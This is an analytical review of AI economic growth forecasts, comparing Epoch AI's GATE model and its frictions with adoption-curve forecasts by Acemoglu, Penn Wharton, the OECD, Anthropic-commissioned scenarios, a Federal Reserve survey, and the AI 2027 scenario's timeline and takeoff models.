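Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and I is the value of the new chips at their normal price. The constant a is two years and the exponent χ (chi) is 4. With these values, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs 1.34 times the normal price, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs ten times. Doubling the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs 1.5 times the normal price.

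Epoch AI based the two years on a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent has weaker support because the paper does not estimate it from data. The paper assumes a steeper penalty than for other capital, arguing that the supply chain for chips is unusually hard to expand.

| Friction | Default | Range or alternative |
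|---|---|---|
| Adjustment time, ordinary capital | 1 year | 0.5 to 2 years |
| Adjustment time, chips | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Cost exponent, chips | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Displaced workers | Move instantly | Never move |
| Research wedge | Off (8 when on) | 2 to 20 |
| Investor uncertainty | Off | User sets the probabilities |

Adjustment costs are a poor substitute for an adoption lag because they delay the development of AI as well as its use. The same chips train new systems and run existing ones. If a user raised the exponent to represent hospitals' slow adoption of AI that reads scans, the change would also slow the training of that AI, even though slow adoption by hospitals doesn't make chip factories harder to build.

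### Workers, research and investor doubt

GATE can make either of two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over. By default, they move immediately to the remaining tasks, which weakens the bottleneck. Under the other assumption, each worker can do only one task and produces nothing useful after losing it. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. With the default ρ, the combined measure of work rises to at most 5.8 times its original level if workers move, and 2.9 times if they don't.

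Neither case covers a worker who takes time to change jobs, such as a radiographer who retrains for two years. The *GATE* paper says that partial movement would make the planner's problem much harder, because the best job for a worker today depends on which tasks AI will automate next. The two extremes bound the effect, but they concern what happens to workers after AI automates their tasks, while an adoption lag would delay the automation itself.

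The research wedge accounts for companies rarely capturing all the benefits of their research, since competitors learn from it too. With a wedge of 8, the planner treats research money as only an eighth as effective as it really is. It plans the whole simulation on that basis and never revises the plan. The wedge has a limited effect because returns to research diminish sharply in GATE. Growth in hardware efficiency depends on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so cutting that spending to an eighth would at first slow the growth by only about 25 percent.

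With investor uncertainty, the planner doesn't know how far automation can go. For example, the user might have the planner assign a 50 percent chance to AI never getting beyond 30 percent of tasks. The planner then invests cautiously until AI passes 30 percent and the doubt disappears. The true path in GATE always leads to full automation, whatever the planner believes, so this friction can delay an AI boom but not prevent it.

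### What GATE predicts

With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and explosive growth begins when somewhere between 50 and 70 percent are automated. In a footnote, they define full automation as AI being capable of every task, even if people still do some of them, so their percentages are closer to capability than to adoption.

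The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI had announced for its Stargate data centres. The planner invests so much because the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and AI could capture much of that value after full automation. A planner who foresees this will give up a lot of consumption to reach full automation sooner. Actual AI investment has grown a lot since then but is still a small fraction of $25 trillion.

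Potlogea and Ho then switch on all three optional frictions: workers who never move, a research wedge of 10, and a planner who assigns a 50 percent chance to automation stopping at 30 percent of tasks. World output still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

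Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. The outputs can also be wrong because the program searches for the best plan by trial and improvement and sometimes stops at a poor one. Epoch suggests changing the inputs slightly to check whether a surprising result persists.

### Do the frictions change dates or only growth rates?

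In principle, these frictions can both delay automation and reduce the output gained from it. The research wedge and investor uncertainty reduce investment, so computing power grows more slowly and AI reaches each share of tasks later. Workers who never move mainly reduce the output gained from each automated task. That could also delay later AI by leaving less money to invest, but a tighter bottleneck makes further automation more valuable, which has the opposite effect.

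The published results for the run with all three frictions do not separate these effects, because Potlogea and Ho report growth by the share of tasks automated without giving the year the economy reaches each share. Growth of 12 percent when 40 percent of tasks are automated might mean that automation is proceeding more slowly, or that each automated task adds less.

GATE's equations suggest that the second explanation could account for much of the difference. If AI is plentiful on the tasks it can do, preventing workers from moving cuts the growth in work from each further automated task by about 40 percent. A pace of automation that would have produced 20 percent growth would then produce about 12 percent. This comparison is rough because growth in the default run at the 40 percent mark is probably above 20 percent and ordinary capital grows too. Still, growth can fall a lot without dates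 changing much.

The investment figures also suggest a fairly small initial delay. According to Potlogea and Ho, the research wedge alone barely changes AI investment in 2025, while adding uncertainty lowers that investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Because GATE's chip costs rise steeply, the last trillion dollars buys few additional chips. Even if the whole cut fell on chips, the planner would get only about 10 to 20 percent fewer new chips in a year when the stock was at least doubling. The delay could grow as these yearly shortfalls accumulated.

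Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried different settings in the model's online version for a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell put full automation in the default run at 2035 or 2040. When Fradkin lowered the effective FLOP gap setting from 55 to 40 percent of the distance between today's largest training run and full automation, very fast growth began in 2028 instead of 2027.

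Benzell also tried the most pessimistic values the website would accept and still got 10 percent growth. He said at one point in the conversation that this would happen in 2030, and at another that it was about ten years away. These runs changed the assumptions about how much computing power AI needs, so they do not show how the frictions affect the date. The runs were also informal, and the program is prone to numerical errors.

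### An investment delay after full automation

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on GATE, published *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments about explosive growth. In Appendix E, they use a simpler calculation to isolate the effect of slow investment, assuming that investment takes time to respond after AI has automated everything.

At that point the economy no longer depends on a limited supply of workers. Output is A × K, where K is all capital, including the chips that run AI, and A is the yearly output from each unit of capital. If people invest a share s of output immediately and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate sA. For example, if A is 1 and people invest 30 percent of output, the economy grows by 30 percent a year.

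Now suppose that investment, I, moves only gradually towards the amount people want to invest:

dI/dt = η(sAK − I)

This is the partial adjustment equation from earlier, applied to investment instead of adoption. The average delay is 1/η (eta) years. When the economy settles into steady growth at rate g, investment equals gK and itself grows at rate g, so the left side of the equation becomes g²K. Substituting and dividing by K gives

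g² + ηg − ηsA = 0

which has the positive solution

g = (−η + √(η² + 4ηsA))/2

| Average investment delay | Growth when sA = 30% a year |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 3 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 13% |

The delay matters because the investment arriving today reflects decisions people made when the economy was smaller. This makes little difference when growth is slow. If sA were 5 percent, a three-year delay would lower growth only to 4.4 percent. When growth is fast, output rises so much in three years that the old plans are far too small for the current economy. To reach 30 percent growth, sA would have to be 57 percent with a three-year delay and 120 percent with a ten-year delay.

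As AI takes over all the work, the economy in GATE approaches the same kind, so its adjustment costs can be compared with these delays. If sA is 30 percent, GATE's default cost for ordinary capital lowers growth to about 26 percent, which is a smaller reduction than a one-year delay causes. If all capital were chips of constant quality, the chip formula would lower growth to about 18 percent, a slightly larger reduction than a three-year delay causes.

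Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation starts with AI already doing every task, so it doesn't model when firms adopt AI. If firms took three years longer to reach that point, the economy would enter this phase three years later and then grow at the same rate g.

The two delays also have different long-run effects. A three-year adoption delay leaves output at about 40 percent of its level in an economy that starts growing at 30 percent immediately, assuming little growth during the wait, and that ratio then stays constant. A three-year investment delay permanently lowers the growth rate, so output is about a third of the no-delay level after ten years and a ninth after twenty. Equal length therefore doesn't make slow investment a valid stand-in for slow adoption.

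### Why further frictions might matter little

Potlogea and Ho expected bottlenecks and the optional frictions to restrain growth more than they did. They attribute this to people being able to build chips and copy AI much faster than they can enlarge the human workforce. Once AI can do a third or a half of the work, the supply of chips and AI copies grows fast enough to outweigh a fairly strong bottleneck. Even when tasks were made much harder to substitute for one another, growth usually still accelerated sharply within the first five years of the simulation.

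They accept that GATE leaves out the diffusion of technology, the robots needed for manual work, and the market power of AI companies. But they point out that it also omits forces that would raise growth. In the model, for instance, AI does not speed up research outside hardware and software, and general productivity stays constant. They also worry that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the forecast looks reasonable is just choosing the answer. They conclude that people should have only moderate confidence in either explosive growth or its absence.

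This is a good argument against certainty that explosive growth is impossible. It is less persuasive as evidence that frictions in general matter little, because none of the three optional frictions delays the use of AI. A model with a ten-year adoption lag might still produce explosive growth eventually, but not 23 percent growth in 2027.

### Objections from economists and an AI researcher

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. World output can grow that fast only if sectors grow that fast on average, and those sectors include housing, mining by hand and cleaning. Fradkin doubts that societies could settle the politics of building homes, finish clinical trials and persuade patients to accept robot surgeons within two years. Potlogea and Ho agree that the 2027 figure is implausible, so the two pairs disagree about how much to trust the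 rest of the model. Fradkin's examples mostly involve slow adoption or slow physical processes, which GATE's chip costs do not represent.

Benzell and Fradkin also object to the way GATE combines tasks. It uses a single number for how well any task substitutes for any other, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus have the same relationship as washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin gives the example of podcast transcripts, which AI has largely automated. The gain is small because without AI the show would not have had transcripts. He concedes that economists often use a single number in this way. This simplification has more effect on how much output each automated task adds than on when AI becomes able to do the task.

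Another criticism concerns GATE's planner, since real AI companies compete and several of them train similar systems at the same time. Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five to allow for this duplication. Because training runs grow so quickly, he thinks the correction might delay progress by only about a year. If he is right, even this much wasted computing power would delay progress less than several years of slow adoption would.

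In a favourable review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that if people could trade every relevant good and insure against every relevant risk, markets would produce the same result as the planner, apart from the benefits and harms that research brings to others. He still wants Epoch AI to study taxes, subsidies and other wedges between private and social returns, because they could have "large effects on timelines" in a model driven by investment. The optional research wedge covers only one such gap, and only underinvestment, although companies racing for a monopoly might invest too much.

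Golub also argues that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. A system that helps an experienced professional today might supervise or replace that person later, but ρ in GATE stays fixed. New tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs, may also appear and could keep the bottleneck in place after AI has learned all of today's work. The GATE paper acknowledges both limitations. Golub does not ask for a changing ρ in this version, but he suspects that many of the conclusions might depend on it.

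He also asks Epoch AI to explain its formula for capital adjustment costs. The request is fair, because this formula and its steeper counterpart for chips account for most of the slowdown in the default run. An economist reading the paper can recognise the usual quadratic form but has little basis for judging whether the exponent for chips should be 3, 4 or 5.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks its forecasts are far too conservative. He objects that the model effectively leaves out superhuman speed or quality and may not account for AI's ability to build chip factories faster. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. His criticism applies directly to the adjustment costs, because GATE keeps them constant even when AI can do every task in building a factory.

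The gap between $25 trillion and what companies spend may be the best clue to what GATE lacks. Potlogea and Ho take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say they can't fully explain it. One possible reason they list is that investors expect regulation to slow adoption. A company that expects hospitals and banks to take ten years to buy its product has good reason to build fewer data centres now, whereas GATE's planner expects to use every chip as soon as it is installed.

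## Macroeconomic forecasts that impose an adoption curve

GATE's planner uses every new chip immediately. Many economists who forecast AI's effect on output instead assume that organisations take years to use tools they could already buy. They estimate the speed of adoption from data, usually on earlier technologies, and enter it directly into the forecast.

Verschuere and Cameron, who built a model of this kind, argue that economists focus too much on what AI can do and too little on how fast it spreads. They divide AI's progress into four rates. The innovation rate is how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, and the deployment rate is how fast firms give workers the tools. The adoption rate, in their narrower use of the word, is how fast organisations redesign their work to benefit from the tools. The displacement rate is how fast AI moves from assisting workers to replacing them. They consider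 the innovation rate the least important for near-term output, citing electricity, which raised productivity only after firms rebuilt their factories around electric motors. In their view, firms have deployed AI widely but redesigned little of their work, so economic statistics still show little effect. Both work for a commodity trading adviser, which may hold investments in AI companies.

This approach also has a practical advantage because forecasters can measure adoption. Korinek and colleagues note that economists can potentially observe each parameter in their model, so they should be able to tell from the next few years of data which scenario is closest to the truth.

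### Acemoglu's product of three factors

The best-known forecast of this type is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If an activity accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, productivity across the whole economy rises by about 0.2 percent. For AI this gives

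gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by share of GDP, are exposed to AI, meaning that it could do most of the work in them. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of these within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. The resulting gain in TFP is 0.66 percent, which implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on the affected tasks. Trials of AI tools often find larger savings in workers' time, but wages are only part of a task's cost.

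The 23 percent is the adoption assumption. Changing it while holding the other two factors constant gives these results:

| Exposed tasks that firms automate | Share of the economy affected | TFP gain over ten years | Addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 46% | 9.2% | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| 100% | 20% | 2.9% | 0.28 points |

Under Acemoglu's assumptions, growth would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points a year even if firms automated every exposed task within the decade, so slow adoption is not the main reason his estimate is so low. For the same 20 percent of tasks, Davidson's formula gives an output gain of 25 to roughly 100 percent. Some of the difference arises because output rises by more than TFP when firms invest in response, but most of it comes from the assumed gain on each task. Davidson assumes that AI can do an almost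 unlimited amount of any task it takes over, while Acemoglu assumes that the task becomes 14 percent cheaper.

Critics have mostly attacked the scope of the calculation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. According to *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026), Acemoglu lists four ways AI can affect production: it can automate tasks, help workers do them, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks for people. His estimate covers the first two. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how much AI will eventually add to output, and a larger gain could still arrive slowly.

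### The cost model behind the 23 percent

Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a 2024 computer vision study in which Svanberg and co-authors examined when a firm would save money by giving a worker's visual task to an equally accurate AI system. Some of the researchers summarise the study in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*.

The researchers identified 414 tasks in the US Department of Labor's list that computer vision could take over in some way. They surveyed people who do these tasks to learn how well a system would have to perform. They estimated the cost of reaching that standard from scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to the data and computing power used to train it, and compared this cost with the wages firms pay for the tasks.

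In a small bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6 percent of the bakers' time. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers. The "last mile" in the title is the work of adapting a general model to one firm's task, which remains expensive even when the general model is free.

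AI could technically do 80 percent of the vision tasks, but automating them would save money for only 23 percent, measured by workers' pay for those tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The figure reflects costs at the time of the study, using 2022 wages. Acemoglu uses it as the share that firms will automate within ten years, and the Penn Wharton forecast below uses it as the starting point for the share they will automate eventually. The study doesn't support applying it to either later date. It also measures when automation becomes worthwhile, not how long firms then take to act. The Brookings article predicts a burst of automation as firms catch up with tasks that are already worth automating, then a slower phase in which further progress has to wait for lower costs or new business models.

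The speed of that second phase depends on how fast costs fall. As costs fall exponentially, the share of tasks worth automating rises roughly linearly. Some tasks would justify a system costing $100 million, while others would not justify one costing $1,000. That range spans five tenfold falls in cost, so each one adds, on average, somewhat less than 20 percentage points to the share. The table starts from 23 percent in 2022 and uses 20 points per tenfold fall to illustrate how the rate of cost decline affects when half of vision work becomes worth automating.

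| Annual fall in system cost | Time for a tenfold fall | Half of vision work worth automating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | early 2050s |
| 20% | 10 years | mid-2030s |
| 50% | 3 years | about 2026 |

These dates are approximate, but they span a quarter of a century. The rate at which costs fall is also easy to overestimate. Chips and algorithms have become cheaper very quickly, but a firm also pays for data and for people to install the system. If these other costs made up half the total and never fell, the total could not fall by more than half.

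The Brookings article argues that language models resemble vision models closely enough for similar economics to apply, though it concedes that their costs are not yet well understood. One difference is that companies usually sell language models as a service to customers in every industry, so each customer pays only a small part of the development cost. In a similar case in the study, where providers serve whole industries at competitive prices, 88 percent of vision work would be worth automating. Using that figure in Acemoglu's formula raises the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.5 percent. This is better treated as a high estimate, because customers would still have to fit the service into their own work.

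### Penn Wharton's curve and the OECD's range

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, adds an explicit adoption path to Acemoglu's formula. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) multiplies the long-run gain by the share of worthwhile tasks for which firms have adopted AI by a given year.

Arnon bases the adoption path on the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after the first mass-market product for each technology, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using that technology at work, and adoption then grew much more slowly. For generative AI, Arnon counts the years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

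The long-run gain in this forecast is larger than Acemoglu's, mainly because Arnon estimates that 40 percent of the economy is exposed instead of 20. Both use the same ratings, in which one category covers tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. Arnon includes these tasks, but Acemoglu leaves them out because he reads the category's score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half the work. This difference in interpretation changes the result as much as doubling the speed of adoption would.

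Arnon also assumes that the gain grows over time. The share of the economy that AI affects rises from just under 10 to about 15 percent over two decades, and labour cost savings rise from 25 to 40 percent. Output is 1.5 percent higher than without AI by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades to less than 0.04.

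Arnon's yearly figures allow a rough test of how much the adoption path matters. AI's contributions to growth in the forecast add up to about 0.6 percent by 2030, so if adoption had started five years later and nothing else had changed, output in 2035 would be about 0.6 percent higher than without AI instead of 1.5 percent. If the entire gain projected for 2075 arrived by 2035, annual growth over the decade would be about 0.2 points higher than in the forecast. Anyone who expects AI to have a large effect would consider all of these outcomes small.

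The historical comparison is also loose, because none of the data on earlier technologies measure the share of tasks that use them. The computer data measure the share of workers who use one, and the cloud computing data measure the share of employees whose firm uses it. For smartphones, an industry counts as having adopted them once 2 percent of its job advertisements mention them. A lawyer who consults a chatbot once a week counts as a user, although AI may be involved in very little of her work. A curve for users will therefore tend to rise earlier than a curve for tasks, and Arnon applies a user curve to tasks.

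The OECD forecasts larger gains. Lennox and Dixon report its estimate that AI will raise productivity in Britain and the United States by 0.4 to 1.3 percent a year over a decade, depending on how fast firms adopt it. After ten years, productivity would be about 4 percent higher with the slowest adoption and 14 percent higher with the fastest. The range for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 percent a year.

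Lennox and Dixon's own model of the Australian economy has no adoption curve. It compares the economy before AI with the economy after everyone has adjusted to it, when output is 29.8 percent higher. They take the adjustment to last roughly two decades, which would add about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. An adjustment of ten years would add 2.6 points a year, and one of forty years less than 0.7. The length of the adjustment therefore matters for forecasting growth in the 2030s, but it doesn't change the final level of output.

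### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In their model AI's effect depends mainly on three quantities: the share of all tasks that AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and the gain each time they do. To a first approximation,

gain in TFP = 0.6 × reach × adoption × gain per use

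where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI reaches 30 percent of tasks, people use it in 40 percent of the instances, and it cuts costs by 0.45 in logarithmic terms, or about 36 percent. The formula then gives a TFP gain of about 3 percent.

In all three scenarios, adoption follows an S-curve that starts at 10 percent in mid-2026 and has a ceiling of 100 percent. Surveys at the end of 2025 found that 18 percent of American firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower starting figure because firms that use AI do so for only a few tasks and only some of the time. They assume that adoption reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent by the start of 2030, depending on the scenario. This is slower than people have recently taken up language models, partly because earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

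Two points and a ceiling determine each curve. Adoption reaches 40 percent in late 2028 on the fast curve and at the start of 2030 on the middle one. The model stops at 2030, but if the curves continued, the slow one would reach 40 percent in early 2034. The rise from 10 to 90 percent would take about 6 years on the fast curve, 9 on the middle one and 19 on the slow one.

GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one. These published results do not isolate the effect of adoption, because AI's abilities, its use and the gain per use all increase from one scenario to the next. The next table uses the paper's equations to separate these factors. It shows the rise in GDP for every combination, assuming that displaced workers find new jobs immediately.

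| Scenario for everything except adoption | 20% adoption | 40% adoption | 60% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 3% | 5% |
| Substantial | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Extreme | 12% | 26% | 43% |

The published scenarios lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Unemployment accounts for most of the difference between 43 percent and the published 32.4 percent.

Tripling adoption roughly triples the gain in output, and slightly more than triples it in the extreme scenario. Moving from the modest to the extreme scenario at a fixed level of adoption multiplies the gain by seven to nine. Within the ranges that Korinek and colleagues consider plausible, assumptions about what AI can do therefore matter more than assumptions about how widely people use it. But even in the extreme scenario, where AI is very capable, slow adoption removes nearly three-quarters of the gain.

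The middle adoption figure matches what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median respondent thought that in 2030 people would use AI for 40 percent of the work tasks it could do. Respondents also expected AI to be more capable than it is in the substantial scenario. With the survey answers as inputs, the model produces a median rise in GDP of 8.6 percent.

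### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

A survey can ask people to assume a level of AI capability and then forecast the economy, which helps to separate views about capability from views about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ran such a survey between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

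Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do the work of any freelance programmer or paralegal and shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were told that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration might delay their use. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

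The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even assuming that machines can outperform people at most work by 2030, economists expect annual growth of only 3.5 percent nearly two decades later, below the average of about 4 percent between 1951 and 1973. In Davidson's simulations, growth exceeds 30 percent a year at a comparable level of capability.

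Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason powerful AI might raise growth so little. Several compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. Others pointed to trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid progress might itself reduce growth by putting people out of work or causing unrest.

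Delay alone could explain the economists' forecast only if it lasted 15 to 20 years or more. If they expected AI of this kind to produce explosive growth after a fixed lag, their forecast of 3.5 percent growth in 2045–49 would mean that the surge had not started by the late 2040s.

The economists' forecasts fit a permanent limit on the effect of rapid AI progress at least as well as they fit an adoption lag. A lag should make that effect grow as more firms adopt AI, but the difference between the economists' two forecasts rises only from 0.8 percentage points in 2025–29 to 1.0 in 2045–49. Bottlenecks would produce this pattern because wider adoption does not remove them. The difference between the AI experts' two forecasts rises from 1.2 points to 2.3, which looks more like slow diffusion.

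The survey cannot reliably distinguish people who expected a temporary surge in growth from people who expected none, because its questions covered only two five-year periods with fifteen years between them. Growth might surge in the 2030s and fall back by 2045, as it does on a small scale in Arnon's forecast once adoption slows.

The median forecasts are also very uncertain. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–49 were 1 and 7 percent. Karger and colleagues estimate that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Adoption lags and bottlenecks are therefore central to this disagreement. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 people invited completed the survey, so the sample may not represent experts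 well, although weighting the economists by experience and location changed the results little.

### Why these models cannot date transformative AI

The main weakness of this approach is that most of the models either hold AI's abilities constant or take them as an external input. Acemoglu's estimate relies on ratings of what language models of the GPT-4 generation could do, and AI has become far more capable since. Fixed ratings are a reasonable basis for estimating what those systems are worth, but not for predicting when much better systems will arrive or how they will affect the economy.

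Under Acemoglu's formula, if AI could do every task and every firm adopted it, a cost saving of 14 percent would raise productivity by about 14 percent, once. An economy with explosive growth of 30 percent a year would grow that much in about six months. A steeper adoption curve would bring the gain forward without making it larger, and growth would then return to its old trend, as it nearly does in Arnon's forecast. Transformative growth would need much larger savings per task, repeated improvements, or both, and these come from better AI. Arnon does allow for better AI, but only by assuming that cost savings rise, and the forecast leaves out any effect of AI on innovation.

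Verschuere and Cameron go further and put a permanent ceiling on automation. They calculate that AI can automate 12 percent of construction and 68 percent of information, technology and finance. They say better models will not raise these limits because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on personal relationships. But better robots could do physical work such as laying bricks, and governments can change regulations. Their model treats some obstacles as permanent when they may only cause long delays, so it would miss a late surge in automation even if its forecast for the next five years were right.

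Korinek and colleagues vary AI's abilities, and in their extreme scenario GDP is growing by more than 15 percent a year by 2030. That date follows from the values they chose for how many tasks AI would reach by 2030 and how much it would save on each. If they had chosen the same values for 2035, the surge would have come about five years later. Research in the model makes workers more productive without making AI better, though they suggest that readers can think of AI's contribution to its own improvement as already included in the gain per use. They do not extend the model beyond 2030 because it covers only cognitive work and leaves out advances in robotics.

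In their model, data on output alone could not reveal the length of the lag, because reach and adoption always enter the equations multiplied together. An economy where AI can do 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of those looks the same as one where AI can do 60 percent and people use it for 20 percent of those, since AI does 12 percent of the work in both. The second economy could automate much more without further progress in AI. To tell the two apart, economists would have to measure capability and use separately.

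The computer-vision study comes closest to producing dates, because it connects the share of tasks worth automating to the falling cost of AI. But it estimates only when a known kind of system becomes affordable for work that firms already do, and the rate at which costs fall is again an input.

A forecaster could take the arrival date of a capability from a model like Davidson's and add an adoption curve from one of these. The curves would need care, because Korinek and colleagues apply a single average adoption rate to everything AI can do. If people use AI in half of all possible instances in 2031, they also assign 50 percent adoption to a task that AI first learns that year. In effect, a hospital that has used AI for paperwork since 2026 would use a new surgical robot just as widely in the robot's first year. If each new ability had its own curve, the most advanced systems would be the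 least used, and the forecast would place their impact later.

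## AI 2027 and its successors, where research inside AI companies comes first

Adoption curves describe customers, but an AI company can use a new system itself before any customer does. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, starts from this idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the five-person writing team, which included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its best systems mainly for AI research. By December 2027 this research has produced superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Most of the economy changes only after that.

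### A story with forecasts behind part of it

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Alexander, lists five supplements that support the narrative. They forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none is devoted to adoption.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. A superhuman coder can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption interferes. It makes no assumption about how many customers use AI.

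The takeoff forecast covers the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, make two estimates for each stage. One is the time, H, that human researchers would need without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. The other is how many times faster software progress becomes when AI helps, which rises from m₁ at the start of the stage to m₂ at the end. If the speed-up rises exponentially as the work advances, the stage takes

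T = (H/m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂)/ln(m₂/m₁)

For example, AI 2027 estimates that people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI speeds up research by 25 times at the start of that period and 250 times by the end, the formula gives 0.3 years, the same as the AI 2027 simulation.

| Milestone reached | Time without AI's help | Speed-up from AI | Model's median date | Date in the story |
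|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 to 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

All the model's dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Even so, the 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The inputs are mostly judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the speed-up of 25. One gave 417, which they thought too high, so they relied on the other two, which gave 26 and 24. Those two drew on informal polls, a survey of eight friends at AI companies and another researcher's interviews with five people.

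This calculation does not include customers, factories or wages. In it, the company also uses each new system for research immediately, so the deployment lag inside the company is zero.

The wider economy does appear in the computing-power supplement, which AI 2027 describes as including a model of chip production. In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power, so its revenue does not cover even that cost. Slow adoption would therefore not stop the research unless investors stopped funding the company, a possibility the story does not explore.

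The March 2027 starting point partly reflects when the authors began writing. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median at that time. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

### From internal use to public release

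OpenBrain builds its first research-focused system, Agent-1, in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after competitors catch up with its previous public model. From Agent-2 onwards, OpenBrain withholds its best systems, partly because they are dangerous and partly because it wants to focus on research.

| System | In use at OpenBrain | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
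| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Withheld; competitors release similar systems in July 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A cheaper, weaker version in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Withheld |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Mid-2028 |

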